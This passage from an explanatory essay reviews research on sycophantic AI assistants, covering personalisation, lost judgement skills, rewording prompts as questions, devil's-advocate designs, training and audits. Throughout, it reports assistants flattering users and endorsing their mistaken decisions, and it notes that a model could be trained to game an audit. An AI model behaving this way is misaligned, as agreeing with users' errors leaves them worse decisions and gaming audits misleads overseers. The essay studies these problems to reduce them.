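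Repetition seems to have mattered more than personalisation. Over the five days, people in every group felt closer to the assistant, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend. The researchers also report that people in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the group with the questionnaire profile did not. The study had no group without an AI, so some of these changes may come from spending a week on difficult relationships and answering the same questions about them every day.

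Across these results and the British ones, personalisation seems to have had small effects on whether people accept advice, but it could still change the advice they get. In the Penn State research, a stored profile made models more agreeable, and an assistant that agrees more often can leave its users' mistakes uncorrected without being more persuasive.

### Judging without the assistant

An assistant that corrects every mistake might still leave its users worse at noticing mistakes themselves. The best-known evidence is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news photos with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed each one with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer.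 After the discussion they judged it again, and finally they judged new items alone.

The assistant raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the third session than in the first. Nearly all of the drop came from people mistaking fakes for real items.

This decline is measured from a test that people took after talking with the assistant in the first session. MIT's own account, Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, wrongly describes the starting point as "before the study started". Scores at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting loss. They fell by 6.8 points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the fall could be due to chance.

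The study also had no group that judged news for a month without an assistant. Such a group might have got worse too, through boredom or because the later fakes happened to be harder. Rani and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible cause and think people partly recovered between sessions. Tiredness could explain the decline only if it increased from one session to the next, which is possible because the final test was longer in the second and third sessions. In the group's earlier single-session experiment with 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the assistant and returned to 60% on new items without it. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people learned little from being corrected, but much weaker evidence that they lost an existing skill.

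Even that finding may not carry over to personal decisions. Whether a photo is fake has a right answer, and there are sometimes visible clues, such as shadows that fall the wrong way, which a person can learn to spot. A bad reason for rejecting a candidate has no clues that definite. The nearest equivalent to learning them is the habit of asking what the other person would say, or what evidence would count against one's view. If an assistant always asks these questions, its users may pick up the habit, or they may not develop it because the assistant does the asking for them.

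The longer trials found no loss of this kind, but they relied on self-reports. Intellectual humility didn't change during Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, and personalisation didn't affect people's confidence in their own abilities in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial. Self-ratings are poor evidence because about a quarter of the people in the news study felt they were getting better at spotting fakes. In a proper test, people would write down, without help, the case against a decision they were about to make. They would do this before and after several months in which some used an assistant and others didn't.

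## Ways to make an assistant question the user's view

A user can ask an assistant for the case against a decision, and a developer can build an assistant that raises it unprompted. Researchers have tested some of these methods only on models, by scoring how sycophantic the replies are. Such tests can't show whether users make better decisions, since a user may ignore even an excellent objection. Researchers have tested fewer methods on people, and hardly any on people making decisions about their own lives.

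### Rewording the question

The manager's message about his candidate announced his decision and invited agreement. He could have sent any of these instead:

| Change | Message |
|---|---|
| None (original) | "I'm going to turn this candidate down, she didn't seem hungry enough. Fair?" |
| Give facts without the preferred answer | "I interviewed someone for a sales job. I talked for most of the hour and she asked no questions. A client's reference praises her patience. What does this tell me about her?" |
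| Turn the assertion into a question | "Does seeming flat in an interview predict poor sales?" |
| Use the third person | "A manager plans to turn down a sales candidate because she didn't seem hungry enough. Is that fair?" |
| Take the other side | "I interviewed for a sales job. The manager did most of the talking, then turned me down for not seeming hungry enough. Was that fair?" |
| Fix the criteria first | "We need someone to sell to difficult clients. What should I look for, and what would count as evidence of it?" |

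Rephrasing assertions as questions has the most direct evidence. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared how models respond to questions and to assertions with the same content. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-5 to write 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question came with ten assertions, five on each side, ranging from a plain statement to "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two of these models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

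Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher. Adding "I believe" or "I am convinced" raised the scores further. But part of this difference is automatic, because a plain question contains no opinion for the assistant to agree with. A better test would check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusion under both wordings. Scores were low overall, with a median of 1. The experiment can't show whether rewording made the replies more accurate, because the topics had no right answers.

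The researchers next had models rewrite each assertion as a question before answering it. Their estimates imply that when a separate model did the rewriting, the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy fell by about 81%. When the answering model did its own rewriting, the odds fell by about 62%, perhaps because the original assertion was still in its context. Telling the model not to be sycophantic, which many users would try first, reduced the odds by about 46%.

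Adding a question mark to a statement would probably not be enough. The manager already ended his message with "Fair?" after stating his decision and his reason. Dubois and colleagues tested messages that were either only questions or only assertions, so their results apply to him only if he leaves out the assertion.

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about 21%. *ELEPHANT* found a larger improvement in GPT-4o, though not consistently in other models, when researchers retold whole quarrels in the third person. The difference may be because "the user" still identifies whose view it is, whereas "a manager" could be anyone. An assistant that remembers earlier chats might still work out that the manager is the user.

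Telling the story from the other side works better as a check on the assistant than as a way to get advice. If a manager retells it from a candidate's side, the assistant may simply side with her. If it approves of the manager in one chat and of the candidate in another, he learns that he can't rely much on either verdict. He should use separate chats and include only what he knows about her side, since any motives he adds will be guesses.

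The closest human evidence on withholding the user's preferred answer from the assistant comes from Batista and Griffiths' number task, in which participants whose assistant ignored their guess found the rule five times as often as those who used the default assistant. There is also some human evidence for fixing criteria first. When people chose between research methods before seeing the results, they no longer favoured the method whose results agreed with their views.

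### Questions and objections during the conversation

People who don't reword their messages could still benefit from an assistant that asks for missing facts, as in the example of Marta and Ben's teacher. Nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to better personal decisions, but there is some evidence that questions help people reason. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, an experiment cited in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), found that people were better at judging whether claims were logical when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated the causes.

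*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and so did materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

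The appeal probably did less because people who already think they are being fair don't know what to change. "Consider the opposite" gives them something to do. An assistant could ask the manager what he would have expected to see if the candidate were highly motivated, and whether the interview gave her a chance to show it. He may realise that an eager candidate would also have said little while he was talking.

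The method also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they see. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected when they listed arguments against the figure. An assistant could ask Owen why 60% might be the wrong share of his savings to put into one company before discussing whether 50% would be better.

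A devil's advocate gives users opposing reasons instead of asking them to think of their own. This is easier for users, but it also makes the reasons easier to dismiss as someone else's. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate powered by a language model on 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from a program that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data.

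GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in group discussions, arguing against the program's prediction in some groups and against the majority's first opinion in others. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout. A control group had no devil's advocate.

Accuracy rose significantly only in groups where the devil's advocate argued against the program and took part throughout. The gain was 0.135 SD, or about 7 percentage points on a case that 60% of groups would otherwise get right. It could be due to chance, because it was barely significant (p = 0.047) and the researchers tested four designs. It came mainly from the kinds of case the program had been trained on, and less from those where the program was least reliable.

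The devil's advocate that argued against the majority made no significant difference, although it most closely matches an assistant that questions what its user already thinks. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may have been unconvincing, or that the challenge made people less confident and less willing to talk. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model would argue better. Still, the experiment offers more support for using a devil's advocate against an AI's mistakes than against a person's own. A user could do this by opening a second chat and asking for the strongest objections to the first chat's answer.

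The groups with the most accurate design rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also found their teammates' information less useful than the control group did (3.82 compared with 4.41). Chiang and colleagues think constant debate caused some discomfort. The devil's advocate sometimes repeated itself, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own".

Some people may value a devil's advocate for reasons other than accuracy. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group felt less isolated because someone else also disagreed with the majority. Another junior member thought that if the decision ended up the same, it was better to save the energy and do without the AI.

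A devil's advocate in hiring could also encourage the manager to change what the job requires. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives its devil's advocate instructions meant to prevent this. The model must choose a rival to the group's favourite applicant and give strong reasons for considering that person, in no more than 75 words, but it may not invent facts or say which qualities matter more. In the manager's case, it could remind him of the woman's reference without claiming that patience matters more than drive.

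Another design requires users to give their own answer before they see the AI's. This is an example of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a recommendation before they accept it. Chiang and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance on AI. Everyone in the experiment on reoffending also made their own prediction before seeing the program's, so any benefit from the devil's advocate was in addition to any benefit from predicting first.

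Answering first would protect the manager from accepting whatever the assistant says about quiet candidates, but it could backfire if he has already half made his decision. He may feel more committed to his answer, and the assistant may agree with it if he shares it. He could avoid influencing the assistant by writing his answer down outside the chat and comparing it with the reply afterwards.

### Changing the model

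Training could help users who never think to ask for an objection. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, which found that training on simple synthetic data reduced sycophancy. Wei's study measured agreement with explicit claims, so it doesn't show that the same training would make assistants question a user's account of a quarrel.

Developers now train against sycophancy directly. According to a source cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), one developer has described adding a reward signal for this purpose after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the rewording experiments, the odds of a reply scoring above any given level for sycophancy were nearly five times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's public summary of that research, suggests that targeted training may explain why newer models did better. But GPT-5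 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the two models' endorsement rates on requests for advice were almost the same.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train assistants for long-term social outcomes as well as for users' immediate satisfaction, but they didn't test this. A developer could randomly give some users a more questioning assistant and ask everyone three months later how their decisions had turned out. If the questioning version raised the share who thought they had decided well from 60% to 63%, the developer would need about 4,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect that many.

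Choosing the right outcome to reward would be harder. A manager who rationalised a hiring decision will probably still defend it three months later, so a developer who rewarded the assistant for the manager's satisfaction would be rewarding successful rationalisation. Facts that he can't reinterpret so easily would be better, such as whether the person he hired is still in the job. But they take longer to collect, and users may not want a company to follow their lives so closely.

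Cheng and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require developers to audit an assistant's behaviour before release, using measures such as the action endorsement rate. An audit might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's launch tests at the time didn't measure. But a developer could pass an audit based on that rate alone by training the assistant to object to everything. Auditors would also need to check that the assistant supports users who are right. Ideally they would test long conversations in the app itself, including its memory.

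### Training people without an AI

People can also learn to question their own views. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments with training designed for intelligence analysts. Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a detective game for about an hour. In the first experiment, which covered confirmation bias, players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements from limited evidence. After each level, they received feedback on how biased they had been and more practice. Of the 243 people who completed the laboratory session, 196 took another test two months later.

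| Reduction in confirmation bias | Immediately | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 SD | 0.58 SD |
| Video | 0.38 SD | 0.26 SD |

The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but players also improved on the other three. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeatedly taking similar tests. Repeated testing wouldn't explain why the game did better than the video, since the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random.

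People who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 immediately afterwards for recognising and telling apart the three biases, compared with 59 for those who had played the game. But the game reduced people's own biases more. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching users about sycophancy, but a lesson that only explains it may have limited effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI moved no further from their leanings than other users.

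Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether debiasing training improves a decision made in another setting. Students worked on a business case about whether to race, in which the evidence for racing was easy to overvalue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that trained students were 29% less likely to choose to race. The effect was as strong after at least 43 days as after 11. Trained students were also less confident in their choice and gave fewer written arguments for racing. *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* concludes that the trained students decided better because they were less inclined to look for confirmation.

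This is better evidence of a lasting benefit than there is for any of the assistant designs. In the month-long experiment with fake news photos, people did well with an assistant's help but seemed to learn little from it. Training would also help users write better questions. But it takes an hour, and the business case was a class exercise in which students had no decision of their own to defend. An assistant could give similar practice and feedback while someone works on a real decision, but no study seems to have compared this with the game.

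### What challenges cost

An assistant that challenges everyone can talk people out of more good decisions than bad ones, as the earlier calculation showed. Even when it changes nobody's mind, it wastes users' time and may worry them needlessly. Asking a question does less damage than arguing the opposite view, because a user with a good answer can give it and move on.

Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting assertions as questions could change what a user meant, make replies evasive when people need clear guidance, or remove reassurance that they need. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend pushed her against a wall writes, "I believe this wasn't my fault." An assistant that turns this into "Was this the woman's fault?" treats her innocence as open to debate. The researchers recommend exceptions for when users explicitly want reassurance, but she may not ask for it, so the assistant would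 also have to recognise when it is warranted.

Challenging someone can also be paternalistic. A man who has spent two years thinking about leaving his job and asks for help with his resignation letter hasn't asked whether he should resign. Questioning him might still be justified if he mentions that he has no savings and a baby due next month. A reasonable default would be for the assistant to raise a serious objection once, explain which of his own aims it affects, and then help him with the letter. More persistence makes sense when a decision could badly hurt someone else or is hard to reverse.

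Users may also abandon an assistant that challenges them. In two of the quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to return to an adviser that had affirmed them than to one that had disapproved. Challenging users more could still help overall, even if some of them leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary assistant objects to 20% of its users' mistakes and a better one objects to 60%, but that anyone who leaves the better one switches to a flattering assistant that objects to 5%. Replacing the ordinary assistant with the better one would still increase the share of mistakes challenged if more than 27% of users stayed. The developer could lose most of its business well before that point, which is a reason to require audits of all developers rather than rely on one to make the change first.

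None of these remedies stops a user from asking again until he gets the answer he wants. The assistant in the earlier example approved only 30% of wrong decisions. But if its answers varied independently between fresh chats, a manager who asked five times about a wrong decision would have an 83% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁵). He could make approval more likely by leaving out the reference or describing the candidate as "passive". He might then dismiss any objections as misunderstandings and treat an approval as the assistant's real opinion.

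A user who keeps asking until the assistant agrees would only ask more often if the assistant were stricter. He could protect himself by choosing the wording and the number of attempts in advance, then counting every reply. If the assistant objects in four out of five replies, he has good reason to reconsider.
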